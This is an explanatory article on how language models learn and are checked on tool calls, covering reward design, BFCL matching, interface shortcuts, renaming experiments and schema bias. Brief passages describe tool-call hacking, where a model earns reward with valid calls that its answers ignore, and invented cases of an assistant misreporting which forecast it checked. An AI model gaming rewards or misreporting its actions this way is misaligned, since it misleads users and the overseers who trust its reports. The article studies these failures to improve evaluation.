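# Overfitting to tool-call formats and subtle tool misuse in language models

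## What is a tool call, and how is it learned and checked?

A tool call is a structured request, naming a tool and its arguments, that a language model writes and a program executes. The model produces only text, so it needs a program to act on that text to fetch a weather forecast, refund an order or edit a file. Developers also call this function calling. An agent, which is a model that carries out a task in several steps, may write many tool calls before it answers.

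Two problems with tool calls are harder to notice than a call that fails with an error message. A model trained on a narrow range of tools can learn how those tools look instead of what they do, and then fail when a developer renames or rearranges them. A model can also write calls that run without an error but are useless or wrong, or that it later misreports. Both problems come from how models learn to call tools and how people check the calls.

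### One call from start to finish

Take forecast(city, date), a weather tool that Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, use as an example. A developer who wants a model to use it writes a tool schema, the declaration of the tool that the model reads. In JSON, a common notation for data, the schema might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "forecast",
  "description": "Returns the weather forecast for a city on a given date.",
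  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the city"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Date as YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["city", "date"]
  }
}
```

OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, says that the company's software inserts tool definitions into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of a conversation, in a syntax the model was trained on. Hugging Face's *Tool use* describes the equivalent for open models, in which a chat template (a script that lays out the conversation as text) takes the tools as JSON schemas or Python functions. In both cases, the tool reaches the model only as text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the company's model, Claude, receives the schema and later the result, but never the code behind the tool.

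Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Oslo on Saturday. The model writes:

```
{"name": "forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "date": "2026-12-12"}}
```

At this point the model has only produced text, and a parser has to find the request in it and turn it into data. The source code of one parser, vLLM's *hermes_tool_parser*, shows how easily a call can get lost (vLLM is open-source software for running models, and Hermes is a family of models). The parser looks for an opening tag that marks a tool call, extracts the text up to the closing tag, loads it as JSON and reads the name and the arguments. If the model leaves out the closing tag, the parser takes everything up to the end of the output, and the call can still go through. If the model leaves out the opening tag, or drops a brace so that the JSON does not load, the parser passes on the whole output as ordinary text. No tool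 runs, and the user may get a line of raw JSON instead of a forecast.

The call format is the notation a model uses to write a tool call. Hermes models write JSON between tags, other models write a line of Python, such as `[forecast(city='Oslo', date='2026-12-12')]`, and others use XML. vLLM's documentation page, *Tool Calling*, lists many parsers, most of which each handle a single model family. The call format, the schemas, and the schemas' grouping and order together make up the interface, which is everything about how an application presents tools and how a model calls them.

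Software can also prevent malformed calls. In constrained decoding, the program that runs the model blocks any next token (a word or part of a word) that would break the schema. OpenAI offers this as "strict mode". vLLM applies it when a developer forces the model to call a tool, but not when the call is optional, so the arguments may then be malformed. Even with constrained decoding, vLLM guarantees only "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

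Once the parser has extracted the call, the application runs it. It sends the city and date to a weather service, receives a result such as {"condition": "rain", "high_c": 3}, and appends it to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and either answers the user or writes another call. This repeats until the model writes no more calls. The recorded sequence of actions and results is called a trajectory.

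The interface can change. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that applications use to find and call tools on outside servers, has one request for listing the tools and another for calling them, and it allows the list to change. Providers also revise their schemas, as Tajdini and colleagues point out, and registries combine tools from different servers.

### Learning from recordings and from rewards

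Training for tool use has relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, according to *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025). The model receives the schema, the request and the conversation so far, and training raises the probability it gives to the next token in the recording. For the Oslo question, the target is every token of the JSON call above, including the word "forecast". The recordings may be single calls, like those from the automated pipeline in *APIGen* (2024), or whole trajectories, usually from a stronger model. Training on whole trajectories is called trajectory fine-tuning.

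Anthropic publishes schemas for a few common tools, such as one for editing files, and has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use exactly these schemas. It tells developers that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. This implies that the difference in reliability comes from Claude's training on the specific schemas, since the tools' functions are the same.

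Qian and colleagues object that imitation ties a model to patterns in the recordings. In their example, a fine-tuned model copies phrases such as "but wait" from the recorded reasoning and still fails to reject a tool that doesn't suit the request.

Reinforcement learning does without a fixed target text. The model writes its own attempts, a program gives each attempt a score, the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt counts only relative to its group. Its advantage is

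A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + η)

where r_i is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and η is a constant that prevents division by zero. Attempts above the mean become more likely, attempts below it less likely. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate the baseline; GRPO takes it from the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the idea as a comparison of several answers to one question. It follows from the formula that where all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from.

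What the model learns then depends on the reward. Qian and colleagues add up two parts. Their format reward is 1 if the output contains the required fields in the required order and 0 otherwise, whatever the fields contain. Their correctness reward compares the model's calls with reference calls, which the training data record as right. It gives points for matching tool names, parameter names and parameter values, and rescales the total:

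R_correct = 6 × (points earned / points available) − 3

The Oslo call is scored out of four points: one for the tool name, one for the parameter names and one for each of the two values. A perfect call gets a reward of 3, or 4 with the format reward. If the model writes Friday's date, it keeps three of the four points and gets 1.5, or 2.5 with the format reward. If it omits the date, it keeps the point for the tool name, half the point for the parameter names and the point for the other value, which gives 1.75 with the format reward. A correctly formatted output in which nothing matches gets −2, and an incorrectly formatted one gets −3.

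*SpaceTools* (2025) describes a blunter baseline that gives a reward of 1 only when the format, tool name and arguments all match the reference exactly. The baseline trains without running any tools. It splits a recorded trajectory of T turns into T separate exercises, each with the conversation so far as input and the recorded next step as the target. *MATCH* (2026) surveys other variants, including a reward whose strictness adapts during training and rewards that also penalize inefficient calling.

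Any reward that compares a tool call with a reference depends only on the request, not on what the tool returns or whether the model uses the result. Question-answering tasks often have the opposite limitation, since they reward only the final answer.

### From a call that parses to an account that is true

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, uses the same kinds of checks as a training reward. The table arranges these checks by how much the checker has to know. Its examples continue the Oslo case, but now the user also wants a picnic moved to Sunday if Saturday is wet.

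| Check | What the checker needs | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The call parses | The model's text | A brace is missing |
| It fits the schema | The schema | The call has no date |
| It matches a reference call | A correct call, written in advance | The date is Friday's |
| It leaves the right final state | A real or simulated environment | The forecast call is right, but the picnic stays on Saturday |
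| The final answer is right | The correct answer | The tool returns rain, and the model announces sun |
| The answer depends on the tool's result | A way to trace or alter the result | The model says "rain", and would have said so whatever the tool returned |
| The model's account is true | A full log of the calls | The model claims to have compared two weather services and called one |

A model can pass a later check after failing an earlier one. For example, it can write an unexpected call, recover and still leave everything in the right state, or it can guess a right answer without reading the result.

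The lower checks are automatic and take little compute, and evaluators often run them in sequence. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) first tests whether the JSON loads, then whether the calls and their parameter names match the reference. If the JSON does not load, the evaluation tries to repair it with a further prompt before continuing, so a stray comma need not count against the model's choice of tool.

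A tool call can fit the schema and still be wrong. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to buy 150 shares. Writing "Sell" instead of "Buy" reverses the order, and writing 1500 instead of 150 commits ten times the money. Both calls have a valid function name and arguments of the right type.

The checks towards the bottom of the table require judgement. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives a judge a scale from 0 to 3 for tool calling. To get the top score, an agent must fill in the inputs properly, interpret the outputs faithfully and acknowledge any errors the tool returned. An agent that ignores, misreads or invents outputs gets the bottom score. No schema or parser can tell these agents apart, because they differ in what they do after the call.

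### How BFCL matches a call without running it

Much published work on tool calling reports scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write that no standard benchmark existed before theirs because it is hard to decide when a call is valid and to collect varied functions from real use. Their method checks the structure of each call instead of running every tool. According to their lay summary, this lets the benchmark grow to thousands of functions.

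Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port of part of the benchmark to another testing framework, shows a complete item. A user describes a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks how likely exactly five sixes are in twenty rolls. The schema declares a function, calc_binomial_probability, with three required arguments: the number of trials n, the number of successes k and the probability p. The reference call is calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6). BFCL runs the calls in this group of items, but the item also has the three parts that structural matching needs, which are a request, a schema and a reference call.

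The matcher turns the model's call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes as a tree-like map of code that leaves out punctuation and white space. For the Oslo call, the tree has the function name forecast at the top and one branch for each argument, with its value at the end. Extra spaces don't affect the match, nor does putting the date before the city. The matcher compares the function name, argument names, types and values with those of the reference. If a task requires several calls, all of them must match or the task counts as failed. A matcher could score the die item without anyone working out a probability, since it would only need to check that 20, 5 and 0.6 are in the right places. *Notation Matters* (2026) notes that the procedure is also deterministic, so the same call always gets the same result.

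When a call is checked by matching it to a reference, the result can depend on how the reference is written. Agarwal and colleagues studied calls that BFCL's matcher had rejected in five datasets and found recurring kinds of unfair rejection. The matcher requires list items to be in the same order as the reference, even where order is irrelevant. It rejects calls that omit an argument, even when the documented default is the same as the expected value. It also rejects calls over differences in capitalization, punctuation and date format, and it cannot properly compare nested objects. The researchers report that the matcher works well on BFCL's own items but poorly on the other datasets. A low matching score can therefore mean a bad model or an unsuitable matcher, and telling which requires examining the rejected calls.

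Matching syntax trees checks only the request, not what happens when it runs, but BFCL also includes other tests. *APIGen* describes a second category of BFCL tests, which runs the generated calls to verify that they work. For multi-turn conversations, BFCL simulates an environment, such as a file system, so that an evaluator can score the state at the end of a turn and give a model credit for repairing its own failed call. Other items test whether a model abstains when it should not call anything, and a format-sensitivity test varies the notation.

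### Shortcut learning

Two models can both answer weather questions with forecast(city, date) but choose the tool in different ways. One picks the tool whose description fits the request. The other has learned to associate weather questions with the word "forecast", or with whichever tool is first in the list. As long as the tool keeps its name and position, the two models write identical calls. These calls match the reference and receive the full 4 under the reward of Qian and colleagues, and in a GRPO group made up of such calls, every advantage is zero. Supervised fine-tuning can't distinguish the models either, because the target text is the same. Tajdini and colleagues argue that the training objective does not favor the model that uses the descriptions.

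In shortcut learning, a model learns a rule that gives the right outputs on the training data but relies on a feature that only accompanies the one that matters. If that feature is part of the training interface (the names, order and notation in the training examples), the rule is an interface shortcut.

This argument shows that training does not rule out the shortcut, but not whether any given model takes it. A model has already learned a great deal about language before tool training, which may well favour reading the description, and it can use the name and the description together. To find out how much it relies on each, one has to change the interface while keeping the task the same. An equivalent interface allows the same actions and produces the same results as the original. Tajdini and colleagues, for instance, change `forecast(city, date)` to `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)` and keep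 the description. This removes the familiar words a model may rely on but leaves what it needs to choose by description.

An interface shortcut differs from memorising individual examples. A model that had only memorised the training example about Oslo would do badly on a question about Bergen, whereas a model with an interface shortcut can handle any city as long as the tool is still named forecast. Tajdini and colleagues therefore describe the failure as one of generalising across interfaces "rather than of fitting noise in the training examples". The usual check for overfitting is to test the model on questions held back from training. A model with an interface shortcut easily passes this test, because the new questions come with the old tools. When people say that a model has overfitted to a tool-call format, they are using "overfitted" in a wider sense that includes interface shortcuts.

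### Broken calls and misused tools

Two invented cases show how calls that break when the interface changes differ from valid calls that misuse a tool.

A travel company trains an assistant with forecast(city, date) and then changes its weather supplier. The new tool is called outlook and takes a place and a day, but its description and data are the same as before. When a user asks about Oslo, the assistant still writes forecast(city="Oslo", date="2026-12-12"). The application returns an error because that tool no longer exists, so the assistant now fails at the same task it could do before.

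At a rival company, the interface has not changed. On Monday a user asks whether it will rain in Oslo on Saturday, and the assistant calls forecast with Monday's date. The call parses, fits the schema and runs. The service correctly reports that Monday will be dry, but the assistant says it checked Saturday's forecast and that Saturday will be dry. This is a silent failure, a wrong outcome that produces no error message. Comparing the call with a reference call would reveal the wrong date, and comparing the reply with the log would reveal that the assistant misreported what it had checked. If a training reward ignores what happens after a call, a model can exploit this through tool-call hacking, in which it earns reward with valid calls while its reasoning and answer do not depend on what the tools return.

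The two problems can also occur together. Suppose the travel company's new tool list includes another tool named forecast, which takes a city and a date and predicts hotel bookings. The assistant's old habit now produces a valid call to the wrong tool, and no error message appears.

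## Does training on one interface make a model depend on it?

Trajectory fine-tuning can make a model depend on the names in its training recordings, though the size of the effect varies greatly between environments. Gu and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). They renamed the actions in 16 test environments and compared models with and without trajectory fine-tuning.

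The environments come from two existing collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. In one environment, a model answers weather questions using 19 functions. Others are text worlds, where the model does household chores (ALFWorld), runs school-science experiments (SciWorld), or finds a product that fits a description (WebShop). There the model writes commands such as `go to desk 1` instead of JSON, but each command still has a name and arguments, like any other tool call.

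### Renaming the actions

The method, PIPE, puts a small program between the model and the environment. The program replaces the action names in the instructions with new ones, then translates the model's actions back before passing them to the environment, which stays the same. At the first level of renaming, each name becomes a synonym that several reviewers have checked. In AgentGym's WebShop, for example, "search" becomes "find" and "click" becomes "press". At the second level, the names become the meaningless symbols z1 and z2. The old names stop working at both levels. At the first level, a model that writes "click" gets an error message with instructions to use "press".

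The new interface is meant to be equivalent to the original, so only a model that relies on an interface shortcut should perform much worse on it. Some of the drop might come from awkward new names, so it is essential to compare the results with those of models without the fine-tuning.

For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models and two Gemma3 models before and after fine-tuning them on recordings from the AgentGym environments. They also tested three OpenAI models for comparison. For AgentBench, they used AgentLM, a family of models that another group had already fine-tuned on agent recordings. "Untrained" in their paper means only that a model had no such fine-tuning, though OpenAI's models have surely seen many tool calls of other kinds.

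The largest drop is on WebShop, where one AgentLM model (labelled 14b in the main results and 13b in later tables) scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols.

The results on AgentGym are more mixed. The table below shows the average scores of the seven models without fine-tuning and of the four fine-tuned models in five of the environments. "Renamed" is the mean of the synonym and symbol scores.

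| Environment | Without fine-tuning: original | Without: renamed | Fine-tuned: original | Fine-tuned: renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 54.2 | 51.3 | 83.5 | 57.3 |
| WebShop | 14.9 | 11.0 | 86.9 | 76.4 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 71.4 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 61.8 |
| Weather | 56.4 | 53.9 | 35.0 | 29.4 |
| SQLGym (database queries) | 12.4 | 8.8 | 11.1 | 11.2 |

On SciWorld, renaming removes most of the fine-tuned models' advantage. On WebShop, they lose about ten points but still score far above anything the other models reach with the original names, so most of their gain there doesn't depend on the words "search" and "click". On SQLGym, renaming changes their scores less than it changes the other models' scores. The averages are only a rough guide because the two groups contain different models, and Weather has only 20 tasks, so one task moves a score by five points.

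### Writing "click" after it has become "press"

In one recorded failure, a fine-tuned model is shopping for a men's dress shirt, and its instructions list "find" and "press" as the valid actions. It writes `click[delft]`, is told that "click" is invalid and that it should use "press", and then writes `click[xx-large]`. In an ALFWorld task, the model tries `go to` again immediately after being told to use `navigate to`. In both tasks, the model fails to use a correction that names the right word, which is worse than overlooking a description at the start of a long prompt.

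Gu and colleagues counted these calls. On SciWorld with synonyms, the fine-tuned Gemma3-4B wrote an average of 13.22 old names per task, Gemma3-12B wrote 8.27, and the two Qwen3 models wrote just under four each. Before fine-tuning, none of the four averaged more than 0.15. Since the comparison uses the same models and environment, it is the paper's most direct evidence that fine-tuning on recordings created the habit.

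The fine-tuned Gemma3-4B wrote the old names 4.02 times per WebShop task when "click" was renamed "press", but only 0.09 times when it was renamed z2. A synonym may prompt the model to use the old word more than a symbol does. But on SciWorld, all four fine-tuned models used the old names about as often with symbols as with synonyms, or more often, so this can't be a general rule.

In SQLGym, the renamed item is the label "sql" that opens a block of code. Gemma3-4B wrote the old label 6.91 times per task before fine-tuning and 0.41 times after. That label is very common in ordinary text about programming, so a strong tendency to use a particular name can come from general pretraining, and fine-tuning can weaken it.

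### Measuring preference when both names work

A drop in score after renaming reflects both a preference for the old names and any other difficulties that renaming creates. To isolate the preference, Gu and colleagues built versions of the environments in which the old name and its synonym do the same thing, listed both in the instructions, and counted how often a model used each.

The simplest measure for one task would be the number of old-name calls divided by the number of new-name calls. If the model never uses the new name, this divides by zero, so the researchers add a constant α to both counts, normally 1. They then have to combine the ratios of K tasks into one number, which they call Interface Reliance:

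IR = exp( (1/K) × Σ log[ (old + α) / (new + α) ] )

Averaging the logarithms of the K ratios and exponentiating the result gives their geometric mean, the K-th root of their product. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and values above 1 mean a preference for the names used in training.

Suppose a model does two shopping tasks. In the first, it writes "click" seven times and never writes "press", so the ratio is (7 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 8. In the second, it writes "press" once and never writes "click", so the ratio is (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = ½. IR is the square root of the product of these ratios, √(8 × ½) = 2. An ordinary average would be 4.25, because the longer task would dominate it.

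A worse defect of the ordinary average is that it can count the same behaviour as a preference for both "click" and "press". Inverting the ratios to measure the preference for "press" gives ⅛ and 2, whose ordinary average is about 1.06, a slight preference for "press". Their geometric mean is ½, the inverse of the original geometric mean of 2.

A model might also favour whichever name comes first in the instructions, so the researchers ran each set of tasks twice, once with the old names first and once with the synonyms first, and averaged the results.

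These are the values on AgentGym's ALFWorld and SciWorld, before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after | SciWorld, before | SciWorld, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.99 | 4.37 | 0.88 | 7.69 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.99 | 1.75 | 0.22 | 4.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.42 | 0.53 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.02 | 1.13 | 0.79 | 3.94 |

Fine-tuning shifted every model towards the old names in both environments. On SciWorld, all four models had favoured the synonyms before fine-tuning, Gemma3-12B strongly, but afterwards they favoured the old names. In several other environments, including the word game Wordle, the values stayed close to 1.

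The largest value in the paper is 15.50, for the smaller of the two AgentLM models in the IR tests on AgentBench's version of ALFWorld. The larger one scored 9.91, against 0.96 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1.23 for Qwen3-14B. The smaller AgentLM model seems to have almost never used the alternative. When α is 1, a model that makes n calls and uses only old names gets a ratio of n + 1, so about 14 or 15 calls per task, all with the old name, would produce a score of 15.50. The paper's values for other choices of α (29.81 for ½ and 8.34 for 2) are consistent with this explanation.

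The highest reliance in the study is on part of the call format. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, PIPE keeps verbs such as "go to" and renames the labels that introduce each line of output, so that "THOUGHT" becomes "THINK" and "ACTION" becomes "MOVE". The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model knows what its actions do.

The n + 1 ceiling also makes IR values from different environments hard to compare. In a task that needs one call, IR can't exceed 2, no matter how strong the preference is.

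### Reliance during training

Reliance on the original names can rise early in training and later fall. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes through a set of agent recordings and tested it after each pass on AgentBench's database environment. Early on, the score with the original names rose while the scores with new names fell, and IR increased. Later, the scores with new names recovered and IR declined a little. A developer who tracked only the score with the original names would have missed the changes in the other scores and in IR, and might have stopped training when the model was most brittle.

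The recovery was weaker in an environment where the model operates a Linux computer, and it appeared mainly when the names were symbols. The researchers take this as a sign that a shortcut is harder to overcome when names carry no meaning, but a stronger recovery with meaningless names suggests the opposite.

On SciWorld, neither Qwen3-8B nor Gemma3-4B really recovered. Both kept a wide gap between original and new names through all eight passes, and their IR fluctuated slightly but stayed high. Longer training therefore does not reliably fix the problem. Other methods target it directly, such as function masking, which hides function names during training, and consistency training across rewritten interfaces.

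Gu and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts when they have to learn many actions from few recordings. SciWorld, with 26 actions, and SQLGym, with one, fit this explanation. Weather fits it poorly, because it has 19 functions and only 311 recordings, yet three of the four fine-tuned models showed no preference for its old names. AgentBench's ALFWorld has two renamed labels and the longest recordings in its collection, so by this explanation it should have been easy, but it produced the highest reliance.

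### How far the drops show a shortcut

Some of the drop after renaming may have nothing to do with training. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers did not fine-tune, also scores far lower on WebShop when symbols replace the action names. In AgentGym's version of WebShop, two of the seven models without fine-tuning dropped sharply with both synonyms and symbols. One fell from 21.9 to 6.68 with synonyms and 7.29 with symbols, and the other fell from 28.34 to 11.57 with synonyms and 16.05 with symbols.

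The symbols can also damage the instructions, because PIPE replaces a name wherever it appears in the text, even where it is an ordinary word. In the crafting game, "inventory" is both a command and the thing the command displays, so the rewritten prompt includes the instruction "look-up the game z2 by z2". The backend accepts the same actions as before, but the prompt has lost part of the command's description as well as its name, which makes the interface harder for the model to understand. Synonyms avoid most of this problem, so a performance drop with synonyms is better evidence of a shortcut than a drop with symbols.

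WebShop poses a second problem. The AgentLM models perform far worse there when the old names stop working, but when both sets of names work, their IR is 1.00 and 0.93, which means they don't prefer the old ones. A model that avoids "press" out of habit should have avoided it in both tests.

The results can be reconciled, because quite different behaviours can produce an IR of 1. A model that always copies whichever name comes first gets exactly 1 once the two orders are averaged, and so does a model that makes no valid call with either name. Gemma3-12B seems to do something like copying on ALFWorld before fine-tuning. Its geometric mean is 0.99 while its ordinary average is 9.25, and the two can only differ this much if the model stuck to one name in some tasks and to the other name in the rest. It is unknown whether AgentLM did the same on WebShop. Its collapse there shows that it is brittle,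 but the two tests don't establish why. The evidence for a habit is much firmer on SciWorld, where the drops, the old-name calls and the IR values are all consistent with one.

Agent-FLAN, another fine-tuned model, was trained on agent data that its developers had mostly rewritten as ordinary conversation. Its scores fell less than AgentLM's after renaming. The more varied, less rigid data may have kept it from learning shortcuts, but the two models differ in more than data layout, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

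The paper's claim became more cautious between versions, and the later wording fits the numbers better. The February 2026 abstract said that trajectory fine-tuning "substantially amplifies" interface shortcuts and that other models stay largely stable. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, says this training "can amplify" reliance on training-time names, with sharp drops "in several environments", and that other agents are "often more stable".

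### Training and testing on both interfaces

PIPE tests how models trained on one set of names handle new names, but not the reverse. To tell whether an interface is hard or just unfamiliar, researchers can train one copy of a model on interface A and another on interface B, then test both copies on both interfaces. Both copies will do worse on B if it is simply harder, but each will do better on the interface it was trained on if it has come to depend on that training.

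May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran this design with Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*. Their agents act by writing Python code that contains tool calls. In one version of the interface, variables persist between turns. In the other, the program wipes them after every turn, so the agent has to rebuild or reprint whatever it needs. The main task is to inspect items with hidden properties and pick the most valuable set under a weight limit. A score of 1 means the agent picked the best possible set.

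| Up to 25 tool calls per turn | Tested with variables kept | Tested with variables wiped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with variables kept | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Trained with variables wiped | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Each copy does better on the interface it trained with. Subtracting one row's difference from the other's gives (0.66 − 0.07) − (0.12 − 0.26) = 0.73. This would be zero if one interface were harder than the other by the same amount for both copies.

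The agent that had learned to store its notes in variables kept trying to do so. With a limit of 25 calls per turn, it couldn't inspect all the items in one turn, so the wipe between turns erased its partial list and it started again. It made an average of 681 inspections per episode but reached only 25.7 different items. With a limit of 80 calls, it could finish the inspection in one turn. It then scored 0.61, compared with 0.77 when variables were kept, but used 4.4 times as many tokens. An evaluator who tested only the 80-call limit would have seen mostly wasted tokens and missed the near-total failure at 25 calls.

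As with "press", the agent had been told which kind of interface it was using, here through the instructions, a status banner and worked examples. The dependence is on how the interface treats stored data, which is a deeper property than a name. The result comes from 25 test problems for each combination, but it establishes, as PIPE can't, that fine-tuning on recordings can teach a model to rely on features of an interface, beyond any effect of one interface being harder to use than another.

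### When the whole harness changes

Developers often move a model between harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools, instructions and limits. Switching harnesses changes many things at once, which makes a drop in score harder to interpret.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, show how much coding harnesses can differ in difficulty. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on attempts from four harnesses and measured how many software problems each version solved. Averaged over the versions, the solve rate was 9.27% in the best harness and 2.14% in the worst, a gap of 7.13 points. Averaged over the harnesses, the best and worst versions differed by only 0.91 points. On a fifth harness, not used in training, neither of the two main training methods clearly improved on the starting model. Solve rates this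 low make it hard to detect an effect of training, but the comparison between harnesses shows that a model can score badly in a new harness because that harness is hard to work with. Schema bias, the variation in success across equivalent tool schemas, raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

*Harness-S* (November 2026) reports that a model trained with its method kept its lead over competing methods in two outside harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw, but scored lower there than in its own harness. Without a copy of the model trained in Claude Code for comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from dependence on the training harness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that performance held up when the same model was tested on the same tasks across several harnesses. DeepSeek's developers say this is consistent with the variety of tool schemas and formats in their training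 data, but the result doesn't show that the variety was the cause.

Moving to a new environment changes even more. According to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), transfer after reinforcement learning depends on the background knowledge an environment requires, as well as on what the agent observes and which actions it has. In a Stanford student project by Liu and Sjoqvist, a model trained with GRPO on a grid world called BabyAI coped well with superficial changes to its prompt but failed on ALFWorld. It had learned to go for the nearest plausible object, which is a poor strategy for chores with several steps. Renaming the model's tools would not reveal this problem, because the model had overfitted to a kind of task.

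### Copying a teacher's habits

Trajectory fine-tuning on a stronger model's recordings is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher". The recordings contain the teacher's choices as well as its tool names and call format. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether students pick up those choices in *When Agents Look the Same*.

Two competent models will make many of the same calls because the task requires them. Any model that cancels a flight must call `cancel_reservation`, for example, but only some first call `get_reservation_details` to double-check. A tool therefore counts as mandatory for a task if every model that succeeded used it, and as optional if only some did. Two models agree on an optional tool when both use it or both skip it. When mandatory tools were counted too, agreement with the reference model was an average of 12.2 percentage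 points higher for models from other companies, entirely because of calls that don't reflect habit.

Action Graph Similarity (AGS) is the average of three scores. The first measures agreement on optional tools. The second compares the order of calls, such as how often a model checks a record after changing it or repeats a call after an error. The third compares how models feed the result of one call into later ones.

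To test the measure on a known case, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 customer-service recordings from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which had contributed no recordings, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. An older measure that compares the overall shape of the call sequences rose by about the same amount for both models, so it couldn't be used to identify which one had supplied the recordings.

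The student became more similar to Claude, its teacher, mostly in how it fed results into later calls, where similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.99. Its similarity to DeepSeek-R1 on this measure also rose, by 0.16, so some of the change probably reflects the student getting better at the tasks. The choice of optional tools is the part closest to a habit, and there the student's agreement with Claude rose by only 0.05, while its agreement with DeepSeek-R1 fell by 0.17.

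The researchers also compared 18 commercial and open models with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among models from other companies, Kimi-K2 in its thinking mode came closest, with an AGS of 82.7%. It agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on optional tools slightly more often than Anthropic's Opus 4.1 did (82.6% against 81.0%). Yang and colleagues read this as a sign of inheritance and point out that Kimi-K2 resembles Claude more than GPT-5. But all eight models they compared with both Claude and GPT-5 were closer to Claude, and the difference was larger for DeepSeek-R1 (7.7 points) than for Kimi-K2 (5.8), so Claude may simply behave more like a typical agent than GPT-5 does.

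The harness can also produce much of the agreement between models. In a preliminary test on 14 tasks, GPT-5 and Claude agreed on optional tools at a rate of 0.21 in a plain harness and 0.76 in OpenHands, whose instructions tell a model to combine actions and use efficient tools. Switching harnesses changed the rate by 0.55 without any training, eleven times the change from fine-tuning on Claude's recordings.

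## How much does success change when the same tools are presented differently?

Reorganising a model's tools can reduce its success from near its best to zero, even when the tools still do the same things. The PIPE experiments renamed actions to test for the effects of fine-tuning. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models and changed much more of the interface, including the number of tools, how each tool takes its arguments and how many calls one action needs. They use the term "schema bias" for the resulting differences in success.

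### Nine ways to rewrite a thermostat tool

The main test has 168 invented tools from twelve areas of daily life, such as home heating, car navigation and calendars. It also has 2,748 user requests, each calling for one to six actions. The requests are chatty and include a remark or two that needs no tool.

Liu and colleagues rewrite the schemas with nine operators in three families. Two operators merge or split tools, four change how a single tool looks, and three spread one action over several calls. The table shows what each operator does to the tool `set_thermostat(zone, mode, temperature)` and how often Qwen3-4B completed its tasks when the operator applied to all the tools.

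| Operator | What happens to the thermostat tool | Qwen3-4B's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original schema | 77% |
| Merge | It becomes one option inside a single tool, `execute` | 36% |
| Split | Heating, cooling and other modes become separate tools | 76% |
| Nest arguments | The three arguments move inside one object, `options` | 77% |
| Rename | Its name becomes `fn_1748c5` | 75% |
| Strip descriptions | The description disappears | 78% |
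| Reorder arguments | Temperature comes first | 78% |
| Transaction | The model opens a transaction, writes each argument and commits | 28% |
| Reference resolution | The model looks up a code for the zone and passes the code | 77% |
| Schema discovery | The model asks which methods exist, then calls one through `invoke` | 7% |

Most operators have several settings, and some schemas combine operators, so there are 31 rewritten schemas besides the original. Under the transaction operator, a single thermostat call becomes five:

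```
begin_set_thermostat()
set_set_thermostat_zone(txn_id, "upstairs")
set_set_thermostat_mode(txn_id, "heat")
set_set_thermostat_temperature(txn_id, 21)
commit_set_thermostat(txn_id)
```

The first call returns the transaction's identifier, `txn_id`, and the heating doesn't change until the last call.

A program called the adapter translates calls in any of the schemas back into the original actions. To verify a new schema, the researchers took the correct actions for a task, expressed them in that schema, ran them through the adapter and checked that the same actions and final state came out. They ran about 50,000 of these checks, which exposed three bugs in the rewriting code before any model took the test and none afterwards.

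This shows that every schema offers a correct route to the same result, but some routes may be longer than others, and some schemas may be harder to understand.

An attempt succeeds only if the model carries out all the required actions and no others. If the model writes a call that the schema doesn't allow, it receives an error message and can try again.

### From zero to 97%

The test covered nine open-weight models with all 32 schemas and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, with 13 of them. Success ranged from zero to 97% across models and schemas, and it could vary almost as much for a single model. Gemma-4-12B completed 79% of tasks with the original schema, none with one kind of merged tool and 76% with another.

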